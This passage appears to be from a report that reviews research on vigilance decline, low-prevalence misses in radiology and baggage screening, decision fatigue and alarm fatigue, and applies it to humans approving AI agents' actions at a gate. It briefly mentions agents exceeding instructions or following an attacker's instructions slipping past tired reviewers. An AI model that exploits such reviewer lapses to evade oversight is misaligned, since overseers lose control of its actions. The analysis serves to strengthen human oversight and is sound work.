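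Only four of these conditions resembled a gate by combining a slow pace with letters, numbers or other symbols. Discrimination fell by an average of 0.78 in three of them and didn't fall in the fourth. Four conditions are too few to predict what would happen when people read commands at a slow pace.

### Why few false alarms make d′ unreliable

Many of the measured losses of discrimination may not be real, because people in these experiments make so few false alarms. Suppose a watcher sees 500 non-targets in each half hour and never reports one. A false alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so researchers often add half a false alarm to the count, which gives a rate of about 0.1%. If the hit rate then falls from 90% to 70%, the calculated d′ drops from 4.4 to 3.6.

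But a higher criterion could have caused the same fall in hits. The true false alarm rate would then have dropped from about one in 1,000 to one in 17,000, a difference that 500 non-targets are far too few to detect. Because the recorded count of false alarms stays at zero, the whole change appears as a loss of discrimination. A single accidental key press would also lower d′ by about 0.3, nearly half the supposed loss.

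Thomson and colleagues tested whether this could explain the results of modern vigilance tasks. People watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects, which are hard to mistake for animals. The other group also saw the names of creatures without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets and drew more false alarms. When the researchers analyzed all the words together, discrimination seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared the targets only with the other creatures' names, the criterion rose and discrimination stayed the same.

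Fraulini and colleagues disputed Thomson and colleagues' argument on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research, including studies with many false alarms. The argument doesn't explain away Mackworth and Taylor's results, for example.

Using another measure doesn't necessarily help. Some researchers replace d′ with A′, which doesn't assume that impressions follow normal curves. But in simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe, A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true discrimination stayed constant.

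### When people stop looking

A watcher may also miss targets because they have looked away or started thinking about something else. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, when they described watching as a series of decisions about whether to attend to the display. Someone who isn't attending makes neither hits nor false alarms, so the standard formulas can wrongly indicate a higher criterion and worse discrimination, as with the reviewer who approves some requests unread.

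Researchers can identify these lapses by varying how obvious the targets are, from barely visible to unmistakable, and plotting the share detected at each level. A higher criterion shifts the curve so that people respond only to stronger signals. Worse discrimination makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people miss even some unmistakable targets. At a gate, approving a blatantly destructive command would be a sign of a lapse, whereas approving a subtly harmful one could have any of the three causes.

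McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found evidence of all three. But when other researchers applied it to a large existing set of results, they attributed the apparent loss of discrimination to lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that later studies using the method have consistently found only a higher criterion and more lapses. McCarley and colleagues published a new analysis in 2026. Its title, as cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026), reports changes in criterion, lapses and guessing "but not sensitivity", the usual term for discrimination.

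The evidence now suggests that the vigilance decrement usually comes from shifts in criterion and lapses of attention, though it doesn't rule out a loss of discrimination in some tasks. Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to reject that loss completely as an explanation, and they call for researchers to repeat the earlier comparisons between tasks with methods that don't produce false declines in discrimination. Clearer prompts at an approval gate would do little to help a reviewer who has stopped reading them.

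### Explanations for the decline

Signal detection theory describes what changes over time but doesn't explain why. Rann and Almor (2025) outline three main explanations in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, and each leads to different expectations about breaks and variety.

According to overload theories, watching is hard work and gradually uses up a limited mental capacity. If so, accuracy should fall faster when events come quickly or make heavy demands on memory, and it should recover with rest. Switching to a different task should help only if the new task is easier or draws on other abilities.

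Underload theories attribute the decline to monotony. As people become bored, their arousal drops and their minds wander, so the decline should be worst when little is happening. Variety should then help about as much as rest, and even a brief interruption should help. Mackworth's phone call fits this explanation. So does an early experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Thirty seconds seems a short time to recover from exhaustion, though it's hard to be sure without knowing how fast the supposed capacity recovers.

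The opportunity-cost explanation is that people keep comparing the value of watching with the value of doing something else, and put in less effort when watching no longer seems worthwhile. A break would then help only if it changed that comparison. Making the task more interesting or rewarding should help more, while a competing task, such as a programmer's own work, should draw effort away. Two recent studies support this explanation. In one, Lupiáñez and colleagues report that when people were more motivated and interested, their performance declined more slowly, and distractions such as mind wandering and using other media increased more slowly.

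Theories of control also involve mind wandering. According to these theories, people still have the capacity to pay attention but become less able to keep it on the task. The theories predict lapses between periods of fairly normal performance. A short break could restore attention, but the person's mind would drift again unless something kept renewing their focus.

Expectations may explain part of the rise in criterion. Craig analyzed 30 studies and found that people tend to report too many targets at first, then bring their responses into line with the true number. Teichner notes that researchers usually gave people a short practice session with much more frequent signals than the test, which may encourage this pattern. Rest shouldn't reverse a change in expectations, so the full recovery after Mackworth's half-hour break suggests that expectations weren't the only cause.

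These explanations are hard to separate because several can operate at once. Rann and Almor had 123 students respond to targets on a screen while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. Declines began at different times depending on the measure, especially when targets came quickly, and the researchers found some support for overload, underload and opportunity cost. Lupiáñez and colleagues, like Klein and Feltmate, expect no single explanation to account for all the evidence.

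### What this means for an accuracy curve

Despite the disagreement about causes, most studies find a similar shape: accuracy falls quickly at first and then levels off. If g(t) is the hit rate after t minutes, a simple approximation based on Teichner's averages is

g(t) = g₀ − D × (1 − 2^(−t/15)),

where g₀ is the hit rate at the start and D is the total loss. Half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes, about 80% by 35 minutes and 94% by the end of an hour.

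In passive monitoring, most of the decline happens early, unlike in the curves in the previous section. Turan's simulated reviewer was perfect for a fixed number of reviews before declining, and the simulated people in FALCON improved before they got worse. Because the decline comes early, shortening a long monitoring session helps less than one might expect. If the hit rate starts at 90% and falls by ten points in total, it averages about 82% over two hours, 83% over one hour and 87% over 15 minutes.

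These percentages only illustrate the general shape of the decline. The ten-point loss comes from people looking for flashes and pointer movements, and these experiments did not measure how much accuracy people lose when they read a command and judge its consequences. The pattern is uncertain even for visual search by professionals, since researchers have looked for the decrement in mammography and not found it.

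The time scale is also hard to transfer to the review of AI actions, because the experiments don't establish whether accuracy depends on minutes or on the number of items. Mackworth's pointer moved 900 times in 15 minutes. A reviewer who gets one request a minute would see 15 in that time and would need 15 hours to see 900. The studies of event rate suggest that pace matters as well as time, but they tested events seconds apart, not minutes. To estimate how one more request affects accuracy, we need data from people who review requests.

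## Rare errors and trained professionals at work

The work of radiologists and airport baggage screeners is closer to reviewing actions at an approval gate than watching a clock hand is. They examine one item at a time, and nearly every item is harmless. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the targets in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, while an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as a permission prompt does. Researchers have studied how many of these professionals' errors occur because targets are rare and how many because the person has been working for a long time.

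### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects that roughly imitated X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the base rate of real targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

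Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. In a later experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes. But making people answer more slowly didn't help in 2007, when Wolfe and colleagues tried it and six other changes described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Pairing up searchers didn't help either. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

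*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains the effect with a multiple-decision model. A searcher examines one part of the image at a time and reports a target if the evidence there meets a criterion. If no part meets it, the searcher eventually gives up and answers "nothing here". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence about each part and give up sooner. In the experiments, the criterion and the time people took to answer "nothing here" changed with how often targets appeared, but discrimination (d′) and the time people took to find a target did not.

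In simplified form, the hit rate is then

h = q × r,

where q is the chance that the searcher reaches the target before giving up, and r is the chance of judging it correctly once there. If both fall from 95% to 80%, the hit rate drops from 90% to 64%. At an approval gate, q matters most for long requests. A reviewer who stops reading a 40-line script after ten lines will miss a destructive command on line 30, however readily they would have refused it.

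Researchers still disagree about parts of the model. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* offers a different explanation for moving displays. Rarity can also have the opposite effect on the criterion. In 2018, Levari and colleagues found that as clear cases became rare, people sorting colored dots, threatening faces and unethical research proposals counted more of the ambiguous ones as targets.

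Feedback may explain the difference. People who learn whether each answer was right tend to become more reluctant to report rare targets, while people who get no feedback can become more willing. Reviewers who must approve AI actions usually find out about needless refusals much sooner than about wrong approvals. That probably makes them more likely to approve, though these experiments didn't test it.

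### Rare targets in professional work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether rarity affects experts in their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped mammograms (breast X-rays) from 50 women with cancer and 50 without into the usual workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. This raised the base rate of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers.

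The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The earlier formulas give a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists needed more evidence in the clinic before recalling a woman for further tests. Discrimination was lower in the clinic (a d′ of 1.4 against 1.8), but 50 cancers are too few to show whether that difference is real.

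The two settings differed in more than the base rate. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, and a needless recall there would not have frightened a patient or used up a clinic appointment. These differences alone could have lowered their criterion. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem but see no way around it, because radiologists would notice at once if half their real patients had cancer.

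A test of newly trained airport screeners avoids this problem because it took place entirely in one setting. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin reports that the screeners searched five sets of bags, with many banned objects in the fourth set and few in the others. They detected a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

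How often each type of target appears may matter too. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes results from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players looked for 78 banned items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The finding draws on millions of searches, although some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognize. If the pattern holds at approval gates, a reviewer who often catches an agent exceeding its instructions could still miss the one request in several thousand where the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

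### Accuracy over a long session

Rarity can keep the hit rate low from the start of the day. It is harder to establish whether the rate also falls as professionals keep working. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four earlier ones from real workplaces. People in an experiment know that a miss will hurt nobody, so they may behave differently than they would at work.

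In some experiments, radiologists miss more abnormalities as they work through a set of images. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed six studies in which readers worked through test sets with many abnormal cases. The hit rate fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans and by eight points over 100 chest X-rays. It hardly changed over 60 bone X-rays, and it rose by 15 points over 27 mammograms. The CT images scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers couldn't slow down for a difficult one.

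A much larger test took place in the English breast screening program, where two experts examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of 30 to 50. In a trial that began in 2012, researchers had the two experts read some batches in opposite orders so that they wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same women. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014), predicted that using opposite orders would increase the number of cancers found, but it did not.

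For the 2024 study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's records to follow 360 experts over much longer sessions. The records covered 1,069,566 women, of whom 8,761 had a cancer found at screening and 2,046 developed symptoms of one within three years. The researchers counted any gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break, then measured how performance changed over the next 200 cases.

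The hit rate did not change significantly. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. The average reading time fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. The experts were recalling fewer healthy women without clearly missing more cancers.

Reversing the batches let the researchers check whether the women seen early simply differed from those seen late. The two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, yet both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went. The pattern could also have arisen because faster experts with lower recall rates chose to work longer sessions, but it was the same when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length.

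The result still does not rule out a modest decline in the hit rate. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a best estimate of about 8% fewer cancers found, with a range from about a fifth fewer to 3% more.

Signal detection theory predicts a loss of about that size. The fall in recalls implies that false alarms dropped from about 4% to 2.6%. If discrimination stayed constant, an expert who caught 80% of cancers at the start would catch about 74% by the end. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest the actual loss may be smaller because the extra women recalled early in a session had only minimal signs of cancer.

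Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of the day, and a smaller share as they worked. A break of 20 minutes or more brought the rate partway back up, with no clear gain in cancers found. Resting seems to have made the experts more willing to recall women but no better at telling which of them had cancer.

### Norwegian screening, baggage and radar

In the Norwegian screening program, the hit rate did fall. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analyzed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. They estimated the hit rate and the false alarm rate at each position in a batch, which ended when the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. The table also gives d′ and the criterion c, calculated from those estimates.

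| Position in batch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

Readers' ability to tell cancers from other cases hardly changes, so a rising threshold for flagging a case can account for almost all of the six-point loss. Median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues attribute about 17% of the decline in cancers found to faster reading.

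The absolute hit rates are too high because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. Part of the decline could also be an artifact, since staff sometimes told radiologists about suspicious cases, and the radiologists then read those first. Backmann and colleagues therefore left the first three positions out of their estimates, but that may not remove the whole effect. The English study could detect when experts changed the reading order, and it excluded those cases.

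Even taken at face value, the Norwegian decline costs little. By the hundredth review, the hit rate is about two percentage points lower than at the start, and so about one point below its average over the hundred. If p·L is $20, as in the worked example, that one-point gap makes the accuracy cost of the hundredth review about 20 cents, compared with $1.20 for the steeper decline in the mammogram study that Zhang and colleagues used. Fewer false alarms would also offset some of the 20 cents.

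Performance may decline sooner when reviewers read more complicated images. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that readers' overall accuracy tended to worsen when they read more than 50 scans in a batch, each containing more images than a mammogram. Long requests at a gate might similarly tire a reviewer faster than short ones, but a count of requests would not reflect that difference.

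Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also summarize a four-month field study of 22 airport baggage screeners by Buser and colleagues. One group worked for the usual 20 minutes at a time, while the other could choose when to stop, up to 60 minutes. Both groups detected about the same share of the simulated threats that airports mix in with real bags, but detection declined over time when bags came through at a high rate. With so few screeners, the study could have missed a small difference between the groups, but its finding about workload is directly relevant to busy gates.

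The evidence from radar operators is thinner. A brief Royal Air Force report from 1944 found that detection fell after 30 minutes among operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. It gave few details of its methods and omitted the number of operators. In 1995, Pigeau and colleagues mixed simulated data into live air traffic for 16 operators and found no decline.

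### Shift length and decision fatigue

Performance might also change over a working day, even if each session is short. Krupinski and colleagues reported in 2010 that radiologists were less accurate at finding bone fractures after a day of clinical work than before it. When less experienced radiologists in Rhode Island read 3D mammograms, their odds of recalling a woman rose by 11.5% with every hour, which compounds to about 55% over four hours, according to RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*. Radiologists with more than five years of experience showed no such increase.

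In Norway, by contrast, breast radiologists became less likely to flag women as the day went on, and both hits and false alarms fell. A tired reviewer could therefore become stricter or more lenient, possibly depending on their experience.

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites findings that an Israeli parole board was more likely to rule in a prisoner's favor early in the day and just after lunch, and that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. Critics argue that the parole study overestimated the effect.

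Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a stricter test on 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. The 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care, and the system assigned incoming calls to nurses almost at random. Between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., nurses finishing the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived. Those finishing had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the new arrivals had worked about half an hour and taken four.

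Andersson and colleagues expected tired nurses to default to their usual rating for that type of complaint, and to choose higher urgency as the safe option. Neither tendency was clearly stronger among the morning nurses. Their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with an interval from just below zero to 0.10. Calls before and after breaks differed slightly in the opposite direction.

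The researchers calculated that the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the effect they predicted. That ratio probably overstates the evidence against a small effect, because their alternative hypothesis allowed for effects larger than the entire five-point urgency scale. Compared with effects that large, almost any small difference looks like no difference. The interval is more informative, and it suggests that an increase of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

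In the same data, differences between callers could easily be mistaken for fatigue among nurses. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight, but people who call at midnight may have different problems from those who call in the morning, when local clinics are open. Approval rates at a gate could mislead in the same way if a programmer tends to start risky work, such as releasing a new version, late in the day.

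Andersson and colleagues measured the nurses' choices but not whether they were right, so the study can't rule out a loss of accuracy. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study that did measure accuracy. Across 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts were less accurate after issuing many forecasts in a day. But busy days may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as the time an analyst has for each forecast.

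### What a developer at a gate lacks

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that predictions from the laboratory literature were wrong for mammography. They warn against assuming that their result applies to other work, and consider it most likely to hold for other self-paced reading of medical images. Developers approving an agent's actions share some but not all of the conditions that may protect these professionals.

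Control over pace is the best-supported protection. In the radiology test sets, performance fell most when images scrolled at a fixed speed, and baggage screeners' performance declined only under a heavy workload. A developer reviewing an agent's requests has only partial control over pace. The agent waits for an answer, but it determines when each request arrives, and the developer's own task stands still until they respond. A developer with several agents waiting may feel as rushed as a baggage screener with a heavy workload.

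Screening experts also read in long, dedicated sessions. Their recall rates fell fastest over the first 40 cases, perhaps because they needed time to settle into a standard. A developer who answers one prompt every ten minutes while writing code may never settle in, and has to remember what the agent was doing each time. The screening data can't be used to measure the effect of these interruptions on accuracy, because the English analysis left out the first case of every session.

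Expertise is harder to compare. The English experts each read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year, and follow-up tests showed whether the women they recalled had cancer. Developers may know their own code as well as these experts know mammograms, but few have practiced spotting harmful agent actions or regularly find out how the actions they approved turned out. The rising recall rate among Rhode Island's less experienced radiologists suggests that long days might affect less practiced reviewers more. Two people also read each English mammogram, whereas a developer is often the only person who sees a request.

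High stakes may help people stay attentive, but they don't remove the effect of rarity. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the wish to reduce illness motivates screening experts, yet the radiologists in Evans's study missed more cancers when they thought patients were waiting for results. Wolfe told Scientific American, in *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, that people can't overcome the effect just by reminding themselves that a target matters. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for finding rare targets reduced the effect, but the base rate still influenced people more than the reward did.

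The screening studies are a better guide than the clock test for a company that employs full-time reviewers and lets them set their own pace. They suggest that the hit rate will fall by a few points over hundreds of items, mostly because reviewers come to need more evidence before they flag one. A larger loss may already be present when the session starts, and shorter sessions would do little to recover it. In Evans's comparison, the gap between clinic and laboratory was 18 points, three times the fall over 300 readings in Norway.

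## Hospital alarms that go unanswered

Radiologists and baggage screeners look at every item, however briefly, but a nurse who hears a patient's monitor alarm may finish another task first or never go. Studies of alarms can therefore show whether and how soon people respond when most demands on their attention turn out to be pointless, which screening studies can't.

### Why most alarms need no action

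A bedside monitor tracks the heart's electrical signals through electrodes on the skin, along with measurements such as blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Some alarms beep and others only show a message. Ordinary movements such as brushing one's teeth can produce a signal that resembles a dangerous rhythm.

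Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Monitors on 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% false. One patient accounted for 45% of all the alarms they checked, mainly because the software missed heartbeats that were weak in six of the seven heart signals. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

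A true alarm may also need no action. Drew and colleagues confirmed that 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, were true, not counting those from a patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Guidelines call for drug treatment only if an episode lasts at least 30 seconds, and 12 of the 168 did. Another patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

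Checking an alarm on the screen can be difficult. The bedside monitors displayed only two of the seven heart signals, and often left out the one that would have shown that an alarm was false. A nurse had to print all seven to see it.

### Response times in a children's hospital

To study whether alarms change how nurses behave, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). Reviewers watched 210 hours of video and classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

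The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door, and compared that time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
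|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, responses were slower at every level of exposure. On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 or more alarms, but the slowest responses took far longer. The statistical model's estimate that ward response times doubled, from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes, does not show this difference. The figures for 80 or more alarms are based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, which may have come from a few patients.

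The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A nurse busy with a second patient might respond slowly while the first patient's alarms pile up, even if the alarms have no effect on response time. The nurse might also have checked the patient an hour earlier and know that the alarms come from a loose sensor.

A larger study at the same hospital accounted for some of these factors. It covered 38 nurses and 100 patients in one inpatient unit over 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Other factors did, as the adjusted medians show.

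| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse had one patient | 3.5 | Nurse had more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse had a year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | They had not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

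This weakens the case that a burst of useless alarms slows nurses down within hours. The question remains open for intensive care, where the 2015 study found the clearest effect, because the later study didn't include intensive care patients.

CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that response times rose slightly with each hour of a shift and that experienced nurses took twice as long to respond as new ones. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) attributes slower responses partly to "chronic alarm fatigue". Years of habituation could explain the gap between new and experienced nurses, but so could a better sense of which alarms can wait.

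The second explanation has some support. CHOP Research Institute reports that nurses reached patients with actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which suggests the nurses knew which alarms mattered. But fifty alarms are too few to show how often a nurse would miss an important one.

Data from Swedish emergency departments also suggest that people keep responding quickly to urgent alarms when alarms are frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analyzed 396,011 alarms at three hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, and for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour for low-severity ones. The busier hospitals averaged about 120 alarms an hour. If the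 relationship is causal and holds at all volumes, that load adds about one second to the confirmation time for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. However, confirming an alarm isn't the same as checking the patient.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The figure doesn't measure how many of those alarms needed a response.

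### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010, a patient at a US medical center died after the monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal investigators, who took this as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that the fatigue contributed to the death.

*Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) reports 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries in the database of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. According to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organization, the database held 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and hospitals and other providers underreport such events.

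The US Food and Drug Administration's database of device problems lists more than 560 alarm-related deaths. They occurred over four years according to the Joint Commission's announcement, but from January 2005 to June 2010 according to Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety*, so the yearly average is either about 140 or about 100. Adding the two databases' totals could count some deaths twice.

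These reports are evidence that a missed alarm can be fatal, but they can't establish how often fatigue is the reason. "Alarm-related" is a broad category. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists similar-sounding alarms and unchanged default settings as problems, along with failure to respond. A report also can't show that the patient would have lived if someone had come sooner. The databases don't count the alarms that staff handled well, so nobody can use them to calculate a miss rate or compare noisy units with quiet ones. Underreporting makes the totals too low, while a tendency to report mainly fatal cases would make alarm failures look deadlier than they are.

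### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

When false alarms make people respond slowly or stop responding, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it with volunteers who received a series of warnings, A, B and C, before an electric shock. They had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz then changed the procedure to try to separate how false alarms affect fear from how they affect protective behavior. The distinction matters because someone can become calmer about an alarm and still respond to it.

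Later experiments varied how often alarms were true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students do a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all or none. Bliss (1993) reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* that more urgent alarms and a harder main task changed response rates only modestly.

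Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true, ignoring them all gives the right response 75% of the time. Answering a random quarter is right only 62.5% of the time:

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625.

Matching also catches only a quarter of the true alarms. Answering every alarm is best if a missed alarm does more than three times as much harm as a needless response, and answering none is best if it does less. Matching falls between these two policies, so it never beats the better one. On Bonafide's ward, where 1% of alarms were actionable, a missed alarm would have to do 99 times as much harm as a needless trip to justify answering all of them. A death easily meets that threshold, but most actionable alarms are not life-threatening, and each trip takes the nurse away from other patients.

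Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more people who followed the all-or-nothing strategy. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while monitoring a simulated chemical plant, whose alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Students gained two points for a correct decision about an alarm and lost two for a wrong one. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. These 35 students also did better at the arithmetic than those with more reliable alarms. Ignoring unreliable alarms was therefore a sensible way to earn points, but only because missing a real problem lost no more points than responding to a false alarm.

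The students in that experiment had no way to check an alarm. When Manzey and colleagues let other students check the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller, even when checking took more effort, though the workload from other tasks did affect the result. Nurses can also check an alarm by walking to the room, and they may already know something about the patient. Bonafide's ward nurses received a text message giving only the room number and the word "monitor", but they knew which child was in that room and how ill the child was.

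A nurse who delays for such reasons is using evidence rather than matching probabilities. On a ward where 1% of alarms are actionable, nurses who responded at random at that same rate would answer only 1% of the actionable alarms. The fast responses to actionable alarms in the 2017 study don't fit that pattern.

### Real alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks and controllers' behavior around 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's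 course before the alert sounded.

The comparison covered only five facilities, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), so it could have missed a small effect. The alerts were also far more reliable than hospital alarms. Between 28% and 58% of them were false, so at least 42% were true at every facility. In a laboratory study by Getty and colleagues, summarized by Manzey and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, and clearly slowed down only when the share fell to 25%. On that evidence, none of the facilities had enough false alerts to produce a cry-wolf effect.

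False alarms are much more common in some systems. Experts reviewing 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace classed 313 as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*. Wickens's result is little reassurance about controllers who work with alerts like those, but it suggests that false alerts do less damage when people have a good independent view of the situation, as controllers with a radar screen do.

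### Whether fewer alarms help

A simple way to reduce alarms is to wait before sounding them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have removed nearly all of those, but every remaining alarm would have sounded 30 seconds later.

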